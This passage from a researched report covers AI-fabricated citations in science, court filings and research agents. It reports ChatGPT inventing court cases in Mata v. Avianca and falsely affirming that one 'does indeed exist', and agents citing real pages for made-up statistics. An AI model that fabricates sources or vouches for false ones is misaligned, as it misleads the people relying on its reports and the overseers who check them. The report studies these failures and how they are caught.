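Most of the gap probably comes from the 23% of references that Topaz and colleagues left out. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the audit as covering references with either a DOI or a PubMed identifier, but Topaz and colleagues write in their letter that they kept those with a PubMed identifier. PubMed assigns identifiers to papers that it indexes, so a reference to a nonexistent paper should normally have none, and the audit would skip it.

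A reader's comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) offers a convincing explanation of how the audit found any fabrications. Few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers, so publishers or PubMed Central usually add them later with software that looks for the closest match. If the matching is too loose, the software attaches a real paper's identifier to an invented reference. On this account, Topaz and colleagues caught mainly the fabrications that had been given a real identifier by mistake. They describe the excluded references as mostly websites, books and reports that PubMed does not index. That may well be right, but invented journal articles without an identifier would also have been excluded.

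There are enough excluded references to account for the difference. The overall rate would reach 27 per 10,000 if about 1.1% of them were fabricated, which is plausible. The two groups also treat doubtful cases differently. At several points, Topaz and colleagues discard references that might be real works cited badly, whereas an unusual change in citing habits would raise Zhao's figure.

Two smaller checks by hand suggest that the higher figure is closer. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), Nature's news team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells citation screening. The company's tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious they looked, and the journalists examined the top 100. They found 65 with at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. That is about one publication in 62, compared with one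 in 458 for Topaz and colleagues in the same year, and the rate could be higher because the journalists did not examine the other 3,900. However, their sample covered all subjects, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked all the references in 50 arXiv survey papers about language models and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references, or 14 per 10,000. Eleven of the 13 came from two papers, so a different choice of 50 papers could easily have given half or double that rate. The combined evidence suggests that between one and four references per thousand were fabricated in most fields by late 2025, and possibly well more than that in the social sciences. These rates are far below the double-digit percentages of fabrications found when models are asked to supply references, presumably because people still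 choose or check most of what they cite.

Both audits date the sharpest rise to mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Publication delays can explain at most part of that lag. Topaz and colleagues point out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, but the rise came just as late in preprints, which appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tools changed, as AI search and research assistants began to produce citations automatically.

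### What moderators, reviewers and publishers missed

Fabricated references are hard to police partly because most affected papers contain only a few. Zhao and colleagues found that the proportion of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Topaz and colleagues found one or two fabrications in 91% of the affected papers they identified. There are extreme cases, such as a surgical paper in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were invented.

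Moderators at arXiv screen submissions with the help of automated tools but don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues found that the fabrication rate in 30,981 manuscripts the moderators had rejected reached 2.2% by August 2025, far above the rate in accepted papers. So moderation removes some of the worst manuscripts, but an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv still got through.

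Journals removed few of the fabricated references from the preprints they published. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, checked the published versions, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The sample includes only preprints that a journal eventually accepted, so it can't show how many others editors rejected. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop many of them. One journal editor told them that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

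Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in which Topaz and colleagues found fake citations by the time of the audit, so readers had no warning. Many of these papers were only a few months old, and in most cases the publisher may not have known about the problem.

People disagree about what publishers should do when a paper contains fake references. Retraction Watch quotes two former journal editors who would retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would correct a paper with one or two incidental fake references, and retract one whose conclusions depend on fake references. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, likewise thinks the response should depend on how much the citation supports the results. By that standard, a fake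 source in a provenance field is a serious case, because the source is there to justify a number.

Conferences in computer science have had much the same experience as journals:

- **NeurIPS 2025.** The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the AI-detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and confirmed at least 100 hallucinated citations in 51 of them, or about 1% of papers. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, put the problem much higher. They estimate that about one NeurIPS paper in twenty from 2025 has at least two likely hallucinated references.
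- **Language-processing conferences.** Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, went through 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the field's main meetings. They found 20 papers with a hallucinated reference in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise from about 0.3% of papers to 2.6%. Badalova and Mayr note that final checks at ACL 2026 turned up nonexistent works in the references of more than 100 accepted papers.
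- **Computing education.** Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, confirmed 3 hallucinated references at the field's largest symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

The two NeurIPS figures differ widely, at least partly because the studies used different definitions. Russinovich and colleagues count a real title with a substantially wrong author list as a failure. Xu and colleagues, who compared only titles, found an invalid reference in 1.5% of NeurIPS papers from 2020 to 2025. They also found that each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers at eight conferences had an invalid reference, rising to 1.61% in 2025. People were evidently citing untraceable works before they had language models.

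The chairs of ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, rejected submissions in which they found hallucinated references. Researchers who submit such references to arXiv now face a one-year ban, which Badalova and Mayr see as a sign of a more rigorous response. Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic punishment, because an author can pick up a fake reference from a database without using a language model.

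### Citation-only entries

When a paper cites a work that Google Scholar cannot match to a document, the search engine may create an entry from the reference alone. Many of these citation-only entries stand for real works, such as old books and technical reports that nobody put online. But a fabricated reference can get an entry in the same way, and a person who later looks it up will find a title, authors, a year and perhaps a count of citing papers.

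For example, Sakai and colleagues describe a Google Scholar listing for a 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from that year's ACL conference. The conference published no such paper, and the researchers could find nothing similar by the listed authors, yet other papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references that have no real publication behind them but are already listed as citations in Google Scholar has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections. Columbia Nursing reports that some of the fabricated references in the Lancet audit have already reached systematic reviews, which clinical guidelines rely on.

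Older errors show how widely a bad reference can spread. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for AugMix, a well-known machine-learning paper, in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations to it. They traced the mistake to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. In their survey, 41.5% of researchers admitted to copying references without checking them. Readers can still find AugMix despite the wrong title because the paper exists, but references to fake papers can spread in the same way.

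Other citations can't be confirmed as either real or fabricated. A 2024 security paper cites a 2018 article on detecting hardware tampering, which Xu and colleagues could find only as a Google Scholar citation entry. The volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. Xu and colleagues suspect that the article is an internal document with restricted access, because a consistent group of researchers cites it, but they still classed it as a "ghost citation". "Unverifiable" would be the better label in a provenance record.

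In the Google Scholar step of their audit, Zhao and colleagues accept a reference if the search returns a clearly matching record or consistent evidence that several papers have cited a work with that title. They need a rule like the second one to avoid counting real but unindexed books as unmatched, but it also lets a fabricated title pass once enough papers repeat it. This can happen when authors copy the reference from other papers, or when different authors ask similar models similar questions and receive the same invented title. As citation-only entries accumulate, the rule will let more fabrications through, and the true increase in fabricated references will be steeper than the measured one.

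For the gas plant, suppose three published papers cite a 2018 valve survey that nobody did, and an AI system then names the survey as the source of the 0.02. If the checker only looks for an entry in Google Scholar, the survey will pass, and the three citing papers will make it look established. The checker has to find the document itself, or at least a record from the publisher or a library that holds a copy.

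### What reference checkers catch and miss

Several free programs now check automatically whether cited works exist. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had already sorted the references by hand into 71 sound ones and 33 with problems, which ranged from unverifiable works to wrong authors and dead DOIs.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
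|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The test is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Even HalluCiteChecker, the tool with the fewest false alarms, flagged 28% of the sound references, and it missed almost half of the bad ones.

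False alarms matter more when fabrications are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 27 of every 10,000 references in PubMed Central are fabricated. If Hallucinator performed as it did in the test, then for every 10,000 references it would catch about 24 of the 27 fabrications and also flag some 3,900 real works, so only about one flag in 165 would point to a fabrication.

Stricter criteria greatly reduce the number of references flagged. Russinovich and colleagues set their program, RefChecker, to ignore differences in year or venue and small variations in names, and to send unresolved references to a second round of web search. In that mode it usually flagged fewer than 1% of the references in conference papers, and one large scan cost about four cents per paper. However, it doesn't report real works cited with the wrong year, which someone would also want to fix in a provenance record.

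Every large audit has needed people to check the suspicious references. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 researchers spent about a month checking them and confirmed 739 as invalid. Sakai and colleagues found 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious reference, of which 295 turned out to contain a hallucinated one. Naddaf and Quill examined the 100 publications selected as most suspicious; 22 had references that proved genuine, and 13 remained unclear.

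İlter's own first audit was the most inaccurate. In the original version of the preprint, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in the 50 survey papers could not be resolved, and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination. A recheck found that none of the 939 "phantoms" was a fabricated reference. The program had broken valid DOIs by adding stray text to the ends of them, and it had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. Nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers that the program had failed to read. In the new audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the source files instead of PDFs and never counted a failed look-up as proof that a work does not exist.

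An apparent citation error sometimes comes from the database rather than the paper. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the records of the ACM, a large computing society and publisher. In the largest group, 229 references, the printed paper was correct and the ACM's stored copy of the reference was garbled.

Sakai and colleagues found that papers with more suspicious references were more likely to contain a fabricated one. About 5% of papers with one suspicious reference contained a fabrication, compared with 61% of papers with four and all ten papers with nine or more. Flags caused by parsing errors tend to be isolated, whereas a model that fabricates one reference has often fabricated several. Counting flags might also help identify fabrications among the entries that one AI session adds to a provenance record.

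General-purpose chatbots also raise false alarms when checking citations. In tests with the CiteAudit benchmark, commercial models such as GPT-5.2 caught many forgeries but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations, according to The Decoder.

Checkers also miss errors in any field they don't compare, so a program that looks only at titles accepts a real title with invented authors. Nine of the 13 fabrications in İlter's audit were what İlter calls chimeric, meaning that they combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Automated author comparison flagged only two of these nine. Two of the nine also had the real work's correct arXiv identifier. None of these tools does a support check, although Zhao and colleagues believe that misattributed citations are more common than fabricated ones.

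Academic databases often lack engineering sources, so not finding a handbook of failure rates there is only weak evidence that it is invented. Someone has to ask the publisher or the plant operator for a copy to find out whether it exists.

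## Court filings and legal research tools

American courts publish many of their opinions in numbered volumes, so a citation in a brief gives the reader an exact place to look. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. If the case isn't there, the citation is wrong. Lawyers have nevertheless filed hundreds of briefs that cite cases no court decided. Because judges explain their rulings in writing, we know unusually well how these citations got into the briefs and who noticed them.

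### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers replied that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit, and they needed cases to support this. Federal judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023) describes what they did next.

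Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had a subscription with limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and the answer cited no cases. When he then typed "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", ChatGPT invented cases. Naser saw the same pattern in the test of ten models, which gave formal references only when asked. Schwartz had also fixed the conclusion in advance, much as an engineer might ask for a source that gives the value 0.02.

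Schwartz looked up one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He cited it anyway, and later explained that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. He had mistaken a fabricated citation for an unverifiable one. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the brief only for style, then signed it and filed it on 1 March 2023.

It took several steps to establish that the cases were fake:

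1. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the claims.
2. The court searched for the cases itself and could not find several of them.
3. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca filed copies or excerpts of eight, six of which ChatGPT had written. Schwartz couldn't find the ninth, which the fake *Varghese* opinion cited.
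4. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that it was not a ruling of that court. Its docket number belonged to another case, and its page number fell within an unrelated opinion.

When the judge asked for the documents, the lawyers sent him text from ChatGPT, which had invented the citations. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist". Anyone who audits a provenance record therefore has to get the source from somewhere other than the system that cited it.

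Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He found bad faith mainly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions involving AI hallucinations, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November. The legal-data company Vaquill analysed the list in October, when it had 2,184 entries. Of these, 1,492 were from the United States, and in about 60% of the US cases the person at fault had no lawyer.

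Charlotin's list includes decisions in which the court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin calls a judgment call. The list isn't meant to cover all fake citations.

Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, and most of the errors in them may never come to light, so an error rate can't be calculated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the list is too short: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all of those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the vendor Clio, divides about 40 million American cases by the number of documented hallucinations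 and arrives at one per 41,000 cases. Clio concedes that the true number is almost certainly higher. The 40 million also include every case in which nobody used AI, so the result is a poor measure of how reliable AI-assisted filings are.

The entries do show which kinds of error people catch. The first three shares below come from the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors, as reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. The last comes from approximate counts in Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), which give nearly the same split for the other three.

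| Category | Share of errors | In a brief | In the valve's provenance field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 53% | No court decided the case | The field names a survey that nobody carried out |
| Misrepresented | 26% | The case is real but does not say what the brief claims | The field cites a real table that covers another type of valve |
| False quotation | 20% | The judge never wrote the quoted words | The field quotes a sentence that the handbook does not contain |
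| Outdated | about 2% | A later court overruled the case | The field cites an old edition whose figure the publisher has since revised |

One filing often contains several kinds of error. Of 50 decisions that Charlotin lists from January 2026, 47 involved a fabricated case, 17 a misrepresented source, 10 a false quotation and 2 an outdated case.

An outdated source can pass both an existence check and a support check, because the old edition exists and does give 0.02. Lawyers handle this with a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, gives a way to catch each kind of mistake. Software can find fake citations by comparing them with the 18 million that the non-profit Free Law Project holds, and a citator finds overturned cases. For a real case that doesn't support the point, Hicks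 recommends only a careful read.

These shares probably understate misrepresentation. Anyone can expose a fabricated case with a quick search, but catching a misrepresented one takes a reader who knows the subject and reads the opinion. The mix of errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

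### Research tools that retrieve real cases

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search their own collections before answering, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools between March and May 2024. The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they couldn't pick questions according to the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

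People with legal training scored every answer by hand. Another scorer, using only the written criteria, rescored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original scores on 85% of them.

Magesh and colleagues score whether an answer is correct separately from whether its sources support it. An answer is misgrounded if it cites sources for its main factual claims but misreads them or relies on ones that don't apply. For example, the US Constitution does protect same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for this is misgrounded, because *Miranda* is about police questioning. They count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. An answer is incomplete if the tool declines to answer or gives no sources for its key points.

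The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers and is calculated from the rounded figures in the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Across all the questions, all three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because it seldom gave a complete answer.

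The range of 17% to 33% includes wrong answers as well as misattributed citations, so it is not a rate of misattributed citations. Magesh and colleagues scored the sources only where the answer was correct. Many of the wrong answers also cited real cases, some for the opposite of what they decided. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* as establishing a rule about loan collateral that the Supreme Court had rejected in that case. In another, it presented the defendant's position, which the court had only described, as the court's own. A system reading an engineering report could make the same mistake if the report mentions a failure rate in order to criticise it.

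Retrieval by similar wording causes other errors. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real opinion by another judge, probably because the plaintiff in that case was named William Luther. The citation would pass a check that only confirms the case exists.

Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on overruled cases without citing them. They suspect that the tool wrote the statement first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, readers had no citation to check for the statements that most needed checking.

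The publishers have since updated these products, so the 2024 rates may no longer hold, but the kinds of error persist. Hicks describes a newer test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. According to Vaquill, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 appeals case, admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

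### How legal databases display fabricated cases

Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), from the University of North Carolina's law library, reports that when Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, added the ruling to their collections, both included the full text of the fake opinion and turned its citations into links. Within days, they had added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image, which people could read but software could not link to.

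Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning above any opinion that discusses fabricated authorities. They leave the citations in place because they are part of the court's record, but don't link them. Westlaw describes the citations as "unverified" in its notice, and Lexis describes them as "unverifiable" in its new one, although many are known to be fabricated. In June 2026, Lexis also planned to tell readers what kind of hallucination each citation was. Both services have occasionally mistakenly linked a fake case to the real one printed at the same volume and page, much as software may have attached real PubMed identifiers to invented papers.

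By 5 June 2026, Lexis had flagged 889 opinions with its older warning and Westlaw had flagged 797. Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases at the start of that month.

Keeping a fake case visible but marked as fabricated, with no working link, seems to have worked better than the handling of invented papers in Google Scholar, where a fake reference can acquire its own entry. UNC Law Library found that only one later court had cited *Varghese*, and it did so while disciplining a lawyer for fake citations. A provenance record could treat failed citations the same way. If someone deleted one instead, another AI system might later propose the same source.

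### Why courts catch these errors

Avianca's lawyers looked for *Varghese* because discrediting the other side's cases helped their client. Other opponents have done the same. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York mortgage appeal in which the opposing lawyer found that six cases in the defendant's brief didn't exist. The defendant's next papers contained more, for a total of 23 fake citations. *The Cases That Don't Exist* (Cringely, 2026) describes a retired Air Force colonel who, while representing himself, caught invented quotations in a Justice Department lawyer's brief.

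Case citations also name a volume and page, so failing to find a case in the index is strong evidence that it doesn't exist, and a court clerk can settle any remaining doubt. The signature on a brief gives the judge someone to question. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, the signer certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the brief's arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. LoDuca's signature didn't prevent the error, because he hadn't read the cases, but it let Judge Castel order him to produce them and punish him when he couldn't.

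These safeguards can all fail. In *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, Belanger (2025) reports that a Georgia appeals court vacated an order because the trial judge had sided with a party who apparently relied on fake cases.

Court filings have opponents who check citations, indexes of cases, and lawyers who can be fined, but a mathematical model built with AI has weaker versions of all three. For the gas plant, the developer and the operator both want the safety proof to go through, so neither gains by showing that the 0.02 figure has no source. A regulator could pay someone for each unsupported assumption they find. Many failure rates come from handbooks and company records, so the indexing is patchy. A provenance record may name software as the responsible agent, and nobody can fine software. An engineer could sign for the model instead, but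 if it has 200 assumptions, the signature means little unless the engineer has time to read the sources.

The model has one advantage over a legal brief, because a company can check the model's numbers against its own records. If the failure rate is 0.02 a year, a company with 100 valves of this type should see about two failures a year. Ten years of good records would show whether the figure was badly wrong, whatever source the AI system had cited. This check would help most with common valves. For a rare type of valve, or a disaster that the plant is supposed never to have, there may be no such records, so the citation matters more.

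### Verification rules and whether sanctions deter

In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida ruled, in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, that everyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June and also covers people without lawyers. Judges can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

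The court also barred Florida's lower courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI, which seems sensible. The legal journalist Joe Patrice argues in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that AI will soon be part of so much software that every filing would carry the disclosure. A disclosure also would not tell the judge which citations to check. Florida's wording clearly requires checking that a cited source exists, but it is less clear whether "accurately cited" also requires checking that the source supports the claim.

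Some judges have gone further with individual lawyers. According to Vaquill, the federal appeals court for the western states fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* in June 2026, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm.

Several sanctioned lawyers made matters worse by fixing or removing a bad citation but keeping the claim it supported. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, someone deleted the fake cases from a brief but left in the statements of law that they had supported. The judge called this a cover-up, and the penalties and costs came to about $110,000. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks but kept the false legal propositions. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times,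 2026) reports that a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven bad quotations in it. Deleting a fabricated source from a provenance field while leaving the 0.02 in the model would be the same mistake, and the safety proof would still succeed.

It is hard to tell whether the penalties deter anyone, but they did not stop the early growth. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, even though the fine in *Mata* was famous. Most penalties are small, with a median of $3,000 for monetary ones, and courts impose them inconsistently. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted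 sanctions.

The worldwide count has fallen during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. Some of the fall may not be real, because decisions can take months to reach the list. Subtracting the quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but Cringely puts the list at just over 700 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added perhaps 200 older cases since. Lawyers may also be making more of the subtle errors that opponents miss. Florida's rule offers a better test, because someone could compare random samples of filings from its courts and from states that kept their old rules, instead of waiting for judges to complain.

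## Research reports and literature reviews written with search

Research agents can misreport the web pages they retrieve, just as legal research tools can misreport real cases. A research agent is a program in which one or more language models search for pages, read them and write a long report with links. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one called "deep research". An engineer who asks one for the failure rate of an emergency shutdown valve might get several pages of text with dozens of links. Most of the links will open, but many of the pages will not support the sentences that cite them.

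### How a research agent works

The agents that Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined divide the work among several models. For the valve, the steps would go roughly like this, and each can introduce an error:

1. A model splits the request into smaller questions and drafts an outline. One agent, MS-Agent, does this before it searches for anything, so the outline may call for a figure that no source gives.
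2. A search engine returns pages that resemble the query. The top result may be about a different type of valve.
3. A model condenses the pages into extracts or summaries. An extract can lose the table heading that limits the figures to subsea valves.
4. Another model writes notes with citations. It may merge two pages and credit both findings to one of them.
5. A main model, the orchestrator, writes the report from the notes. It can drop a citation, attach it to the wrong sentence or add a number that none of the notes contain.
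6. The agent adds the links. It may copy an address from the search results, or a model may write the address itself and produce one that never existed.

Search reduces the number of invented works because the agent has real addresses to copy, but a language model still selects the address to put after each sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) attributes part of the mismatch between claims and cited pages to retrieval by similarity. A page can closely resemble a claim without supporting it, and may even contradict it.

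Hirsch and colleagues measured how often each step introduces errors. They ran three open-source agents on 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per question from each step. A language model then compared each sentence with the step's input, so that errors carried over from earlier steps would not count against that step.

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
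| Extracting passages from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not reported |
| Summarising search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Writing notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing chapters | no such step | 61.6% | no such step |
| Assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents made few mistakes when they worked on one page at a time. AI-Q summarises all the pages that a query returns together, while the other two agents summarise each page separately, which probably explains much of the difference in the second row. The choice of model also matters. TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, while the other two use a much stronger one for the final step.

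Many errors in the notes never reach the report, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced unsupported sentences in the final reports back to the step that caused them. In AI-Q's reports, cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation, and 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors. In these cases, the claim was in the material the orchestrator had received, but the report left out the citation, cited too few of the sources or relied on a note that had no source. Someone with the agent's log could repair many of these errors.

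TrajectoryKit's errors were worse. Its cited sources supported only 7.1% of the sentences that needed a citation, and 95% of its errors were claims that its own material did not support. It repeatedly made up a precise statistic and cited a real page that does not contain it.

Hirsch and colleagues also tested two simple fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70%, but the standard error on each figure is about four points, so this gain could be due to chance. The extracts also raised citation precision, which scores each citation instead of each sentence, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

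### Dead links and invented links

A dead link may point to a page that has gone offline or to one that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old copies of web pages, to distinguish the two. The researchers counted a dead link's address as invented if the archive held no copy of the page, although the archive may have missed some real pages.

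Across ten models and agents, mostly from 2025, between 5% and 18% of links were dead and between 3% and 13% were invented. Google's research agent had the highest rates, with 18.5% dead and 13.3% invented. OpenAI's research agent had 10.1% dead but only 3.5% invented, so most of its dead links had once worked. For four OpenAI models with ordinary search, none of the dead links had an archived copy. Those models may have generated the addresses instead of copying them from search results.

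Dead links are fairly easy to fix. The researchers gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

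The experiment did not test whether the remaining links supported the text. A model that has to replace a dead link can find a live page on the same topic and leave the claim unchanged, much as some sanctioned lawyers removed fake cases but kept the claims.

### Audits of live links

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited nine public search and research systems in August 2025, asking each one 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A program split each answer into statements and downloaded the full text of the sources.

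For each answer, the researchers built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. A cell in the citation grid *C* is 1 if the statement cites the source. A cell in the support grid *F* is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Two measures follow, with the grids multiplied cell by cell:

- citation accuracy = sum of (*C* × *F*) / sum of *C*
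- citation thoroughness = sum of (*C* × *F*) / sum of *F*

In their worked example, an answer contains seven citations, of which four are right, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support grid has ten filled cells, so thoroughness is 4/10. These are the results for the research agents, with GPT-5's ordinary search for comparison:

| System | Sources listed per answer | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
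|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 13.5 | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

Some of these figures are doubtful. The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. It also reports that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate, meaning that the source supported the statement, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that listed sources supported only 2.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements. The audit left out about 15% of the links because the program could not read the pages. The citation accuracy column is probably the safest to use, and even there the best agent got about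 one citation in five wrong.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 newer models on 130 research questions. They gave each model web search and checked three things about every citation: whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
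|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 evaluations, but the cited page supported the facts it was cited for less than half the time. Newer versions were not reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

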